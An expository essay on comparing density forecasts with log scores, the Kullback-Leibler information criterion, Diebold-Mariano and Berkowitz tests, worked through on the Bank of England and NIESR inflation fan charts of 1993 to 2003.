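# Comparing Density Forecasts Out of Sample: Predictive Accuracy Tests and the Kullback-Leibler Information Criterion

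## Density forecasts and how their accuracy is measured

A density forecast, also called a predictive density, is a full probability distribution for a future value. A point forecast of next year's inflation is a single number, such as 2%, while a density forecast gives a probability for every range of outcomes, such as below zero or between 1% and 3%. The Bank of England, Norges Bank and Sveriges Riksbank publish their density forecasts as fan charts (Bassetti, Casarin and Ravazzolo, *Density Forecasting*, 2019). The bands widen as the forecast reaches further ahead.

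A density forecast is hard to judge because the outcome is a single number. If inflation turns out to be 3.1%, we still don't observe the true density, meaning the distribution that produced that figure given the information available beforehand. A measure of accuracy can therefore use only the forecast and the outcome. Since every model simplifies the economy or market it describes, the practical question is usually which of several wrong forecasts is closest to the true density.

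### Why a point forecast is not enough

Suppose two forecasters both give a point forecast of 2% for next year's inflation, and both use a normal distribution. One chooses a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points and the other 1.5. The chance of inflation above 3% is then about 2% under the first forecast and 25% under the second.

For a daily stock return the point forecast is even less useful, because the mean is close to zero on almost any day and what matters is the spread. If returns are normal with a standard deviation of 1%, a fall of more than 3% happens about once in 740 trading days, or roughly every three years. With a standard deviation of 2%, it happens about once in 15 days. A bank that sets aside capital against losses needs to know which standard deviation applies. *Predictive Density Evaluation* (Corradi and Swanson, 2005) gives this as a standard case for density forecasts,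 along with that of an investor dividing money between stocks and bonds. The mean alone is enough for someone whose loss grows with the square of the forecast error, but that is a rather special case.

The simplest way to build a density forecast is to take a regression's prediction as the mean and the estimated variance of its errors as the variance, and to assume that the errors are normal. For example, when a variable is regressed on its own previous value, with a coefficient of 0.8 and errors with standard deviation 1, the forecast's standard deviation is 1 at one step ahead, 1.28 at two and 1.43 at three. The forecast fans out because each further step adds a new shock to the fading effects of earlier ones. This method treats the estimated coefficients as exact, which Bassetti and colleagues warn can cause serious problems in small samples or when the errors are not normal. Bootstrap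 and Bayesian methods account for the uncertainty in the coefficients. Measures of accuracy apply to the finished density, regardless of how it was produced.

### The log score and the KLIC

The distribution function F(u) of a forecast is the forecast probability of an outcome at or below u. The density f(u) is the slope of F, so it is high around the values that are likely under the forecast. The log score, ln f(y), is the logarithm of the forecast density at the outcome y, and higher is better. If inflation turns out to be 2.2%, the narrow forecast above scores −0.31 and the wide one −1.33. If it is 3.1%, the narrow forecast scores −2.65 and the wide one −1.59.

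The log score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is best when the forecaster reports the true distribution. The density f(y) without the logarithm is not a proper score, because it can favor overconfident forecasts. If the true density is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, a forecaster who reports it averages 0.282, while one who halves the standard deviation averages 0.357. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which uses distribution functions instead of densities, is proper too. The log score is also local, meaning that it depends only on the density at the value that occurred. As Gelman, Hwang and Vehtari (2013) explain in *Understanding predictive information criteria for Bayesian models*, it is the only score, up to rescaling, that is both proper and local.

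The Kullback-Leibler information criterion, or KLIC, turns the log score into a distance from the truth. Write f₀ for the true density and E for the average over outcomes Y that come from it. Then

KLIC(f) = E[ln f₀(Y) − ln f(Y)].

The Kullback-Leibler information criterion is the expected amount by which the log score of the true density f₀ exceeds that of the forecast f. It is never negative, because the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average, and the average of f(Y)/f₀(Y) under f₀ is at most 1, whose logarithm is zero. It equals zero only when the two densities agree, which is why the log score is proper.

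For a true N(0, 1) and a normal forecast with mean m and standard deviation s, the formula works out to

KLIC = ln s + (1 + m²)/(2s²) − 1/2.

Three wrong forecasts show how it behaves.

| Forecast | KLIC | Shortfall in log score when the outcome is y |
|---|---|---|
| Mean 0.5, standard deviation 1 | 0.125 | 0.125 − 0.5y |
| Mean 0, standard deviation 2 | 0.318 | 0.693 − 0.375y² |
| Mean 0, standard deviation 0.5 | 0.807 | 1.5y² − 0.693 |

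Since y averages 0 and y² averages 1, the KLIC follows directly from the last column. The column also shows why overconfidence is penalized more heavily than excess width. A forecast with twice the true standard deviation scores at most 0.693 below the true density in any one period, and it scores higher than the true density when the outcome is far from zero. A forecast with half the true standard deviation outscores the true density about half the time, whenever y lies within 0.68 of zero, but by at most 0.693. It scores 5.3 below the true density at y = 2 and 12.8 below at y = 3. The difference between the two penalties grows with the size of the error: a standard deviation ten times too large gives a KLIC of 1.8, and one ten times too small gives 47.

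A risk manager may welcome this, since outcomes far outside the forecast range are the costly ones. It also means one extreme observation can decide a comparison between two forecasts.

### How the true density drops out

Nobody can compute a KLIC from real data, because f₀ is in it. Vuong (1989), in *Likelihood ratio tests for model selection and non-nested hypotheses*, built a test on the fact that a comparison does not need it. Take two forecasts, f₁ and f₂, and subtract one KLIC from the other:

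KLIC(f₂) − KLIC(f₁) = E[ln f₀(Y) − ln f₂(Y)] − E[ln f₀(Y) − ln f₁(Y)] = E[ln f₁(Y) − ln f₂(Y)].

The ln f₀ terms cancel. What remains is the expected difference in log scores, and anyone who has the two forecasts and a run of outcomes can estimate it with a sample average. Call the difference in period t

dₜ = ln f₁(yₜ) − ln f₂(yₜ),

so that a positive value favours forecast 1. Let forecast 1 be the one in the table with its mean off by 0.5, and forecast 2 the one that is twice too wide. The average of dₜ settles at 0.318 − 0.125 = 0.193, and the forecast with the wrong centre wins.

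Cancelling f₀ also removes the absolute distance of each forecast from f₀. KLICs of 5.125 and 5.318 would give the same difference of 0.193. The comparison can therefore identify the better forecast but cannot show whether either is accurate.

Vuong assumed independent observations and scored models on the data used to fit them. Observations in economic and financial series are not independent. A fitted model will generally predict new data less well than the data it was fitted to, and Gelman and colleagues stress that this holds even when the model family contains the true distribution. The remedy for a time series is to score forecasts out of sample, on outcomes later than any the model has used.

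### The Diebold-Mariano statistic

An average score difference of 0.193 could be luck. The test that Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano proposed in 1995 for point forecasts carries over to log scores with almost no change. Suppose there are P out-of-sample periods, and let d̄ be the average of dₜ over them. The null hypothesis is

H₀: E[dₜ] = 0.

In words, the two forecasts are equally far from the truth by the KLIC, and both may be wrong. The statistic divides the average by its standard error:

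DM = d̄ / (σ̂/√P).

When H₀ holds and P is large, DM behaves like a draw from N(0, 1). At the 5% level the test rejects if DM lies beyond ±1.96, and the sign identifies the better forecast. (Some authors define scores so that lower is better, which flips the sign.)

The delicate ingredient is σ̂². If the score differences were independent over time, their ordinary variance would do. They rarely are, so the usual choice is a HAC variance, an estimate that allows for autocorrelation and for changing variance:

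σ̂² = γ̂₀ + 2(w₁γ̂₁ + w₂γ̂₂ + … + w_Lγ̂_L).

Here γ̂ⱼ is the sample covariance between score differences j periods apart, and the weights wⱼ = 1 − j/(L + 1) decrease as j rises to a maximum lag L. The correction can be large. If score differences follow a first-order autoregression with coefficient 0.5, the correct σ² is three times the ordinary variance, and a statistic that should be 1.2 comes out as 2.1 if the ordinary variance is used.

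Forecasts several steps ahead have autocorrelated errors because their horizons overlap. Four successive quarterly forecasts for one year ahead share many of the same shocks. The errors of ideal k-step-ahead forecasts depend on one another for at most k − 1 periods, so Diebold and Mariano suggested using the covariances up to lag k − 1. In a comparison of two common variance estimators in *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015), one tends to give larger variances and therefore smaller test statistics, particularly in long samples. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, found that in short samples the estimated variance for multi-step forecasts is frequently negative, so the test statistic cannot be computed. Declining weights like those above prevent negative estimates.

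The normal approximation also needs the score differences to be stationary, with a stable mean and covariances, and to have short memory, meaning their dependence dies out quickly. *Proper scoring rules for evaluating asymmetry in density forecasting* (2020) reports that Michael McCracken found slow decay of this dependence to be the most frequent problem in economic applications.

A test's size is the probability that it rejects a true null hypothesis, which should be 5% for a test at the 5% level. Its power is the probability that it rejects a false one. When the forecast with its mean off by 0.5 is compared with the forecast that is twice too wide, and outcomes are independent, the score difference has a mean of 0.193 and a standard deviation of 0.73 across periods. Under the normal approximation, a test at the 5% level then has a power of about 39% with 40 outcomes, which is ten years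 of quarterly data, and about 75% with 100. So a failure to reject in a short macroeconomic sample is weak evidence that two forecasts are equally good.

### Forecasts from estimated models

Most density forecasts come from models with estimated parameters. The forecaster uses the first R of T observations for the initial estimation and scores forecasts on the remaining P. Under a fixed scheme, the forecaster keeps the initial estimates for every forecast. Under a rolling scheme, the forecaster re-estimates the parameters before each forecast using the latest R observations, and under a recursive scheme, using all data so far. Rolling estimation adapts faster than recursive estimation when the economy changes, but it discards older data that remain useful when the economy is stable.

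A model is misspecified if no value of its parameters gives the true density. Maximum likelihood estimates of such a model converge to the pseudo-true parameter, the value that brings the model closest to the true density as measured by the KLIC. When a normal model is fitted to fat-tailed stock returns, for example, the pseudo-true parameters are the true mean and variance, but the model's tails are still too thin.

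The gap between the estimates and the pseudo-true values adds randomness to the test statistic. Corradi and Swanson, following Kenneth West, explain that this parameter estimation error drops out in large samples when P is small relative to R, or when the same loss function is used for estimation and evaluation. Maximum likelihood with the log score meets the second condition. The expected log score peaks at the pseudo-true value, so its slope there is zero and small estimation errors hardly change it.

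The argument fails when one model contains the other as a special case and the smaller model is true. The two forecasts then coincide at the pseudo-true parameters, d̄ and its standard error both shrink to zero, and DM is no longer normally distributed. Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht (2024), in *Predictive Ability Tests with Possibly Overlapping Models*, fix this by adding a random perturbation to the statistic's numerator and denominator. Raffaella Giacomini and Halbert White instead keep the estimation window at a fixed length, so the estimates never converge and the test compares forecasts with their estimation noise included. Their test therefore compares forecasting methods as people use them, which differs slightly from testing which model is closer to the truth at its best parameters.

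### Is this forecast correct, or is it closer than that one?

The log score suits comparisons. Another tool addresses a single forecast. The probability integral transform, or PIT, is the forecast's cumulative probability at the value that occurred, z = F(y). If the forecast gave a 30% chance to inflation at or below the rate that came about, the PIT is 0.30. For a correct forecast with a continuous, increasing F, the PIT is uniform on [0, 1]. For any r between 0 and 1:

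P(Z ≤ r) = P(F(Y) ≤ r), by the definition of Z;

P(F(Y) ≤ r) = P(Y ≤ F⁻¹(r)), because F is increasing;

P(Y ≤ F⁻¹(r)) = F(F⁻¹(r)) = r, because F is the true distribution function of Y.

An overconfident forecast produces a U-shaped histogram of PITs, because too many outcomes land in its tails. For example, if the truth is N(0, 1) and the forecast's standard deviation is 0.5, about 41% of outcomes land in the outer tenth of the forecast distribution (5% in each tail). If the forecast is too wide, with a standard deviation of 2, only about one outcome in a thousand lands in those tails, and the histogram has a hump in the middle.

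Diebold, Gunther and Tay (1998), in *Evaluating Density Forecasts with Applications to Financial Risk Management*, proved that if one-step forecasts use the full past of the series and are all correct, the PITs are independent as well as uniform. Each PIT is uniform whatever happened before, so the past doesn't help predict it. They showed why both properties matter by simulating 8,000 returns with fat tails and alternating periods of high and low volatility, estimating on the first half and forecasting the second. One of their forecasts used the overall distribution of the first 4,000 returns for every day. Its PIT histogram was almost perfectly flat, but the squared deviations of the PITs from their mean were strongly autocorrelated because the forecast did not account for changes in volatility. They preferred histograms and correlation plots to a formal test of uniformity, because a rejection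 alone doesn't show what is wrong with the forecast.

A forecast can pass both checks and still be less accurate than another that passes them. Suppose each outcome is the sum of two independent N(0, 1) shocks. An analyst sees one shock in advance and forecasts a normal distribution centred on it with variance 1. Her colleague sees neither shock and forecasts N(0, 2). Each forecast is correct given what the forecaster knows, and both produce uniform, independent PITs, but the analyst's average log score is higher by 0.347 per period. The PIT shows whether a forecast describes its own uncertainty correctly, while the score difference also reflects how much the forecaster knew.

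Corradi and Swanson object to using correctness tests to choose among models. If a researcher tests two different models for correctness, one after the other, at least one of them must be wrong, and the critical values for one of the tests may be invalid. Forty quarters of inflation may also be too few to reject either of two poor models, while thousands of daily returns may be enough to reject both. Either way, the researcher doesn't learn which to use. A comparison test allows for both models being wrong. With dozens of competitors, the best can win by luck, and White's reality check accounts for that. Mitchell and Hall (2005), in *Evaluating, Comparing and Combining Density Forecasts Using the KLIC*, use the KLIC both to test correctness and to compare models, relying on its equivalence with Berkowitz's test on the PITs.

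Diebold and colleagues pointed out that every user prefers the correct density to any other, whatever their loss function, but no ranking of two wrong densities suits every user. Suppose the true density is N(0, 1), and one forecast has mean 0 and standard deviation 2, while another has mean 1 and standard deviation 1. A user who needs only the mean prefers the first forecast. A user who needs the average of y², which is truly 1, prefers the second, because it gives 2 and the first gives 4. The KLIC is 0.318 for the first forecast and 0.5 for the second, so it ranks them as the user who needs the mean does.

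The KLIC is one defensible choice among several. Corradi and Swanson call it sensible because it selects the model that on average gave higher probability to what happened, but they find it awkward to use for questions about one range, such as the chance of inflation between 0.5% and 1.5%. For those questions they prefer a squared-error measure, though they see no general reason to consider either measure more natural.

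## The Bank of England and NIESR inflation fan charts, 1993 to 2003

From 1993 the Bank of England and the National Institute of Economic and Social Research (NIESR), a London research institute, each published forecasts of UK inflation every quarter with a measure of their uncertainty. Mitchell and Hall, who both held posts at NIESR, turned the two series into density forecasts and compared their log scores. They also added a test of whether a single forecast is correct. In one of the comparisons, the paper's text and its log scores imply different winners.

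The Bank of England and NIESR each made 42 forecasts of RPIX inflation one year ahead, from the first quarter of 1993 to the second quarter of 2003. RPIX inflation is the annual rise in the retail prices index excluding mortgage interest payments, and it was the main target of UK monetary policy at the time. The horizon counts as five quarters because forecasters don't yet know inflation in the quarter in which they publish. The Bank's forecasts assumed unchanged interest rates, but Mitchell and Hall treat them as ordinary forecasts because interest rates hardly affect inflation within a year.

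It was a calm decade. All 42 outcomes lay between 1.9% and 3.2%.

### From a fan chart to a density

A fan chart shows bands, and a formula lies behind them. Until the end of 1995 the Bank's formula was a normal distribution whose width came from the average size of past errors. From February 1996 the Bank used a two-piece normal distribution, which can lean to one side. Wallis (2004), in *An Assessment of Bank of England and National Institute Inflation Forecast Uncertainties*, sets out the construction. Take the left half of a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ₁, take the right half of one with the same mean and standard deviation σ₂, and rescale the halves so that they meet at μ:

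f(x) = A exp(−(x − μ)²/(2σ₁²)) for x ≤ μ,

f(x) = A exp(−(x − μ)²/(2σ₂²)) for x > μ,

with A = √(2/π)/(σ₁ + σ₂). The peak, or mode, is at μ. If σ₂ is larger than σ₁, more than half the probability lies above the mode, and the mean exceeds the mode by √(2/π)(σ₂ − σ₁). The variance is (1 − 2/π)(σ₂ − σ₁)² + σ₁σ₂. Writing Φ for the standard normal distribution function, the PIT of an outcome y is

F(y) = [2σ₁/(σ₁ + σ₂)] Φ((y − μ)/σ₁) for y ≤ μ,

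F(y) = (σ₁ − σ₂)/(σ₁ + σ₂) + [2σ₂/(σ₁ + σ₂)] Φ((y − μ)/σ₂) for y > μ.

The November 1997 chart was the most skewed of the period. Its mode was 2.19%, its mean 2.72% and its standard deviation 0.75. Solving the expressions for the mean and the variance gives σ₁ = 0.38 and σ₂ = 1.05, so the chart put 27% of the probability below the mode and 73% above it. Inflation a year later was 2.53%. The second line of the PIT formula gives −0.464 + 1.464 × Φ(0.324) = 0.45, so the outcome was above the mode but slightly below the median.

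The Bank published the mode, median and mean, a skew figure (the mean minus the mode) and an "uncertainty" figure σ, but not σ₁ and σ₂. The uncertainty figure satisfies σ² = (1 + γ)σ₁² = (1 − γ)σ₂², where γ is a skewness parameter, and it equals the standard deviation only when the chart is symmetric. In the November 1997 chart σ works out at 0.51, while the standard deviation is 0.75. Wallis reports that he and other researchers mistook σ for the standard deviation until the Bank clarified its meaning in 2003.

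The chart's skew represented the judgement of the Monetary Policy Committee, which took over the forecasts in August 1997, about whether inflation was more likely to overshoot or undershoot. The Bank treated the mode as its central projection. Wallis (1999), in *Asymmetric density forecasts of inflation and the Bank of England's fan chart*, objected that the mode understates average inflation over a run of years, and average inflation defines monetary stability.

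NIESR's densities were simpler than the Bank's. Each was normal and centred on a point forecast from the institute's macroeconomic model, with a standard deviation equal to that of the institute's past forecast errors at the same horizon. NIESR published the densities as a table of probabilities for ranges of inflation.

Mitchell and Hall reconstructed part of the NIESR series. Before 1996 the institute published only its average absolute error, and they set the standard deviation for those years at 2 percentage points. NIESR gave a year-ahead width only in the last quarter of each year, so they assumed that the same width applied in the other three. In an earlier paper on the same data, *Density Forecast Combination* (2004), Hall and Mitchell concede that it is in a sense unfair to judge the institute on densities it did not explicitly publish.

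For example, NIESR's forecast from early 1999 was much wider than the Bank's. The Bank's forecast had a mean of 2.58% and a standard deviation of 0.62, which gives a 90% range of about 1.6% to 3.6%. NIESR's had a mean of 2.37% and a standard deviation of 1.8, with a 90% range of −0.6% to 5.3%. Inflation turned out to be 2.09%.

### Berkowitz's test

Berkowitz's test, published in 2001, checks a single series of forecasts for correctness, and it starts from the PITs. The steps are these.

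1. Compute the PIT of each outcome, zₜ = Fₜ(yₜ).
2. Convert it to z*ₜ = Φ⁻¹(zₜ), the value with the same cumulative probability under a standard normal distribution. If the forecasts are correct, the PITs are uniform and the z* are N(0, 1). For a normal forecast, z* is just the forecast error divided by the forecast's standard deviation.
3. Fit a first-order autoregression, z*ₜ = μ + ρz*ₜ₋₁ + εₜ, with normal errors of variance σ². (Here μ and σ describe the z*, not the fan chart.)
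4. Compare the log-likelihood L at the fitted values with its value at μ = 0, σ² = 1 and ρ = 0, which is what correct one-step forecasts imply.

The statistic is

LR = 2[L(μ̂, σ̂², ρ̂) − L(0, 1, 0)].

Under the null hypothesis, LR follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, one for each restriction, so the test rejects at the 5% level when LR exceeds 7.81.

Mitchell and Hall, following Bao, Lee and Saltoglu, show that this statistic is an estimate of the KLIC multiplied by 2T, where T is the number of forecasts. The argument changes variables from y to z*. Let f₀ be the true density of y, f the forecast density and p the true density of z*. Then p(z*) = f₀(y)|dy/dz*|. If the outcomes came from f instead, z* would be standard normal, so φ(z*) = f(y)|dy/dz*|, where φ is the standard normal density. Dividing the first equation by the second and taking logs gives

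ln f₀(y) − ln f(y) = ln p(z*) − ln φ(z*).

The average of the left side is the KLIC, with its unknown f₀. The right side contains an unknown too, but p has a natural reference point in N(0, 1), and a researcher can fit a model for it. With Berkowitz's autoregression as that model, the sum of the right side over T periods is exactly the difference between the two log-likelihoods. Hence

LR = 2T × KLIC.

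If the researcher drops the autoregressive term and fits only a mean and a variance, the estimate has a simple form:

KLIC = ½(μ̂² + σ̂² − 1 − ln σ̂²).

The Bank's 42 values of z* have a mean of −0.06 and a variance of 0.43, which gives a KLIC of 0.14. The LR statistic is 84 × 0.14, or about 12, above the 5% critical value of 5.99 for two restrictions. A variance well below 1 means outcomes fell closer to the centre of the forecasts than they should have, so the fans were too wide. NIESR's z* have a variance of only 0.19, and the same formula gives a KLIC of 0.43.

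Because the alternative is a normal distribution, the test can detect only a wrong mean, a wrong variance and first-order dependence. If z* were +1 half the time and −1 the other half, its mean would be 0, its variance 1 and LR close to zero, even though no outcome would ever land near the middle of the forecast or far out in its tails. The test also misses skewness and fat tails, so researchers often add a separate normality test. When Hall and Mitchell did so, they rejected normality for NIESR's z* (p = 0.008) but not for the Bank's (p = 0.70). Bao and colleagues proposed fitting a more flexible density for z* in place of the normal.

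The five-quarter horizon causes a different problem, because adjacent forecasts overlap in four of their five quarters. If every quarter's shock counted equally, adjacent errors would have a correlation of 0.8 even for ideal forecasts. Wallis measured autocorrelations of 0.51 in the errors and 0.53 in the PITs for 22 of the Bank's year-ahead forecasts. For current-quarter forecasts, which don't overlap, the figures were −0.04 and 0.07. The restriction ρ = 0 is therefore wrong for year-ahead forecasts, since even ideal ones can violate it.

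Mitchell and Hall therefore rely on the two-restriction version, which tests only the mean and the variance. This version no longer tests for autocorrelation, but its critical values still assume independent observations, so it will reject too often when z* is autocorrelated. Their description of it as robust to the dependence is too generous. The finding that both institutions' fans were too wide does not depend on this, because Hall and Mitchell also ran a version with a HAC variance, which rejects with p = 0.002 for the Bank and p < 0.001 for NIESR.

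### The results

Mitchell and Hall scored each institution's published forecasts and a modified version of them. For the Bank, they replaced the two-piece normal with an ordinary normal that has the same mean and variance. For NIESR, they kept the point forecasts and recomputed the standard deviation every quarter from the errors in the latest 20 quarters, using only errors known at the time.

| Forecast | Root mean squared error | Average log score | PIT-based KLIC (mean and variance) | p-value for KLIC = 0 |
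|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank, as published | 0.53 | −0.83 | 0.14 | 0.003 |
| Bank, without skew | 0.53 | −0.83 | 0.14 | 0.003 |
| NIESR, as published | 0.83 | −1.57 | 0.43 | below 0.001 |
| NIESR, rolling width | 0.83 | −1.21 | 0.02 | 0.435 |

The Bank's point forecasts look much better than NIESR's, but a Diebold-Mariano test on squared errors gives a statistic of only 1.19. The statistic is low because almost nine tenths of the gap in squared errors comes from NIESR's four 1993 forecasts. Hall and Mitchell's list of individual forecasts shows that these four put inflation between 4.2% and 4.9%, and it came in between 2.2% and 2.7%. Because the four overlap, they amount to little more than one bad episode, which can't establish a lasting difference in skill.

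The density comparison gives a statistic of 10.01 in the Bank's favour. Log scores computed from the listed forecasts put the Bank ahead in 40 of the 42 quarters, by an average of 0.74 with a standard deviation of 0.30, so the Bank's density at the outcome was typically about twice NIESR's. One of the two exceptions is a near tie, and the other is the spring 2002 forecast, when the Bank expected inflation of 2.05% with a standard deviation of 0.52 and the outcome was 2.9%.

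A HAC variance estimated from 42 overlapping observations is not very reliable, so the exact figure of 10.01 deserves little weight, but no plausible correction would reverse such a consistent lead. It is less clear how far the result generalises, because NIESR's densities scored worse in quarter after quarter largely due to one decision about how to set their width. The Bank of England's *Assessing the MPC's fan charts* (2005) warns that with so few charts it is hard to tell forecasting ability from luck.

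The Bank's skew made no detectable difference to forecast accuracy. The test statistic comparing the published charts with their symmetric versions is 0.37. There was little difference to detect, because 19 of the 42 published charts were already symmetric, and even in the very lopsided chart of November 1997 the skew raised the log score by only 0.03. The data therefore don't settle whether the committee's view of the balance of risks held any information, but they do show that dropping the skew would have barely reduced accuracy.

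### Why the fans were too wide

Until 2002 NIESR set the width of its fan charts from forecast errors going back to 1982. Inflation in the 1980s was higher and more volatile than it was after 1993, and errors from the earlier period made the later forecasts far too wide. Apart from the four made in 1993, every NIESR forecast has a PIT between 0.24 and 0.71, so none of those 38 outcomes fell in the top or bottom fifth of its forecast distribution. When NIESR moved the starting date to the early 1990s, the standard deviation of its year-ahead forecast fell from 1.67 to 0.71.

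In 1996 three NIESR economists wrote that past errors probably overstated current uncertainty because government policy on inflation had changed, but the institute kept the long window for another six years. According to Mitchell and Hall, *The National Institute Density Forecasts of Inflation* (Mitchell, 2005) shows that a forecaster tracking the errors as they arrived could have detected the break by late 1996.

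The Bank's fans were also too wide. In the 22 forecasts that Wallis examined, two thirds of the outcomes fell within the central 50% band. The forecast standard deviations ranged from 0.48 to 0.79, while the standard deviation of the errors was 0.42. The excess width was smaller because the Bank looked at forecast errors over the previous ten years and then applied judgement.

The rolling-width version shows how easily NIESR could have corrected the problem. It passes the test of mean and variance with a p-value of 0.435, while the Bank's forecasts fail it over the full period. (From the third quarter of 1997 onwards the Bank's forecasts pass as well, with p = 0.097.)

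### Two measures, two winners

Mitchell and Hall state that the rolling-width NIESR forecasts are significantly better than the Bank's, citing a statistic of 4.55. The PIT-based KLICs support this conclusion, at 0.02 for NIESR and 0.14 for the Bank, but the average log scores favour the Bank, at −0.83 against −1.21 for NIESR.

Both measures are supposed to estimate the same difference between two KLICs, so a forecast that leads by 0.38 on one should not trail by 0.12 on the other.

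The trouble comes from the density p. In the identity above, p is the density of z* given everything the forecaster could have known when making that particular forecast, and it may differ from one quarter to the next. In practice a researcher fits one density to all the z* together. Write pₜ for the first and p for the second. The KLIC then splits into two parts:

KLIC = E[ln p(z*) − ln φ(z*)] + E[ln pₜ(z*) − ln p(z*)].

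The first part measures calibration, that is, whether the z* taken together look standard normal. The second part, which is never negative, measures available information that the forecast did not use. A PIT-based KLIC estimates only the first part. The second does not cancel when one forecast's KLIC is subtracted from another's, because some forecasters use more information than others.

The example of the analyst and her colleague from the previous section illustrates this. The outcome is y = x + e, where x is the shock that only the analyst sees in advance. The colleague again forecasts N(0, 2), but the analyst is now too cautious and forecasts N(x, 1.44), with a standard deviation of 1.2 when it should be 1.

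| Forecast | Variance of z* | PIT-based KLIC | Expected log score | True KLIC, given x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N(0, 2) | 1 | 0 | −1.77 | 0.35 |
| N(x, 1.44) | 0.69 | 0.03 | −1.45 | 0.03 |

A PIT-based KLIC ranks the colleague's forecast above the analyst's because his PITs are perfect and hers are not. But her forecast is more than ten times closer to the truth. Her KLIC is due entirely to miscalibration, while his is due entirely to information he didn't use.

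Forecasters in other fields know the distinction well. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts of epidemics* (2021) uses the same N(0, 2) forecast as an example of a forecast that is calibrated but not ideal. *Probabilistic Recalibration of Forecasts* (2019) compares weather forecasts based on long-run averages with forecasts that make perfect use of current observations. Both are equally well calibrated, but the second is sharper (more concentrated) purely because it uses more information. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (Pohle, 2020) builds a general account of accuracy from the same two properties.

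The UK data fit this explanation closely. A normal forecast whose stated standard deviation equals the actual size of its errors, s, has an average log score of −1.419 − ln s. This gives −0.78 for the Bank, whose errors were 0.53, and −1.23 for NIESR, whose errors were 0.83. The actual scores were −0.83 and −1.21. The Bank lost about 0.05 because its fans were too wide. NIESR's rolling width matched its errors almost exactly, but it still scored lower because those errors were more than 50% larger than the Bank's.

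The explanation is different after the middle of 1997. NIESR's point forecasts were then nearly as good as the Bank's, with errors of 0.45 against 0.40, but the log score of the rolling-width version was still 0.29 lower (−0.90 against −0.61). A constant width would have scored as low as −0.90 only if it had been nearly twice the correct size or more than a third too small. The PIT test would have detected either error, but it found no evidence of miscalibration (p = 0.53). The widths must therefore have been too large in some quarters and too small in others, so that they were about right on average, as one would expect from a 20-quarter window that at first included the large errors of 1993 and later dropped them.

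Researchers disagree about whether this weakness matters in practice. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) used a similar example to argue that calibration tests need a separate criterion of sharpness. Mitchell and Wallis (2011), in *Evaluating Density Forecasts*, reply that the example is unrealistic for time series, and that existing methods, including those based on the KLIC, distinguish good forecasts from bad in a more realistic example. Tsyplakov (2011), in a comment with the same title, finds that neither side defines calibration clearly enough and stresses the advantage of scoring rules.

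The reply is partly convincing for one-step forecasts. If x is persistent, the colleague who ignores it will have autocorrelated PITs, which a test of Berkowitz's third restriction will detect. The reply fails at a five-quarter horizon, because good forecasts also have autocorrelated PITs and the version of the test that Mitchell and Hall prefer leaves autocorrelation out. The log score is therefore most needed for year-ahead forecasts.

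### What the published statistic measures

The statistic of 4.55 could come from log scores or from PITs. If it comes from log scores, it favours the Bank, and the sentence in the paper is wrong about which forecaster did better.

The log-score reading is much more likely. Mitchell and Hall call it more convenient to write the test in terms of log scores, since that avoids having to specify p. The comparison of the Bank with NIESR's published forecasts can be used as a check, because Hall and Mitchell list every mean, standard deviation and outcome behind it. Log scores computed from the list average −0.83 and −1.58, within 0.01 of the published averages, and give an HAC test statistic of about 11. The PIT-based version gives about 2. The published statistic is 10.01, so it must be based on log scores, and the 4.55 is directly below it in the same table.

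The size of the statistic, 4.55, is further evidence that it comes from the log-score lead. A PIT-based lead of 0.12 would need a standard error of 0.027 to give that statistic. The quarter-to-quarter variation in the Bank's PIT terms alone implies a standard error of about 0.057, so the NIESR terms would have to move closely with the Bank's to bring it down to 0.027. A log-score lead of 0.38 would need a standard error of 0.084, which is unremarkable.

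The sign of the 4.55 doesn't settle which forecast is better. Every statistic in the table is positive, including the two in which the Bank is plainly ahead, so under a consistent sign convention the 4.55 would also favour the Bank. But the table may report absolute values. Hall and Mitchell's slides for a talk on the same work, *Creating and Evaluating Combinations of Density Forecasts*, describe the Bank's densities and the rolling-width NIESR densities as "also different" but don't identify which is better.

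The published list does not include the rolling-width NIESR forecasts, and Mitchell and Hall refer readers to Mitchell's 2005 article for them. Until someone reruns the test with that series, the safest reading is that the rolling-width forecasts were better calibrated than the Bank's but less accurate by the log score, probably significantly so.

### Combining the two charts

Averaging several point forecasts often beats the best of them, and Mitchell and Hall wanted to know whether the same holds for densities. They used a linear opinion pool, which is a weighted average of the two densities:

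f(y) = w₁f₁(y) + w₂f₂(y), with w₁ + w₂ = 1.

The weights come from the KLICs:

w₁ = exp(−KLIC₁) / [exp(−KLIC₁) + exp(−KLIC₂)].

The Bank's KLIC is 0.14 and NIESR's is 0.43, which gives them weights of 0.57 and 0.43 in the pooled forecast. The pooled forecast did worse than the Bank's alone. Its average log score was −1.08 against −0.83, and its PIT-based KLIC was 0.35. The text of the paper compares this KLIC with 0.33 for the Bank, but that figure includes the autocorrelation term. The comparable figure is 0.14, so the pool did much worse compared with the Bank than the text suggests. When Mitchell and Hall re-estimated the weights each quarter from past data only, the pool's KLIC was 0.39 and the Bank's was 0.10.

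At a typical outcome, NIESR's density was a little less than half as high as the Bank's. A pool that gives NIESR a weight of 0.43 therefore has a density about 0.57 + 0.43 × 0.48 = 0.78 times the Bank's, and ln 0.78 = −0.25, which matches the loss from −0.83 to −1.08.

Pooling also widens the forecast density. The variance of a linear pool is the weighted average of the individual variances plus a term for the disagreement between the means, so it can never fall below that average. For the forecasts of early 1999, the pool's standard deviation is 1.27, about twice the Bank's 0.62. The Bank's fans were already too wide, and pooling them with an even wider density could only add to the excess width.

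The weights are part of the problem. Mitchell and Hall point out that the formula hardly reacts to differences in accuracy. Even if one forecast were perfect, with a KLIC of 0, a rival with a KLIC of 0.43 would receive a weight of 0.39. In their simulations, the KLICs had to differ by more than 1 before the weights moved far from one half.

They motivate the formula as a Bayesian probability that each forecast is the best one. But a Bayesian who starts from equal odds would sum the score differences over all the quarters, whereas the formula averages them. The sum here is 42 × 0.74, or about 31, which puts practically all the weight on the Bank. Because the forecasts overlap, the 42 quarters contain less evidence than this sum implies, but even a tenth of the sum would give the Bank about 96% of the weight.

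The formula also has the same weakness as the PIT-based KLIC. It gives the Bank a weight of 0.47 and the rolling-width NIESR forecasts 0.53, even though the NIESR forecasts have the lower log score. Using average log scores in the same formula would give the Bank 0.59.

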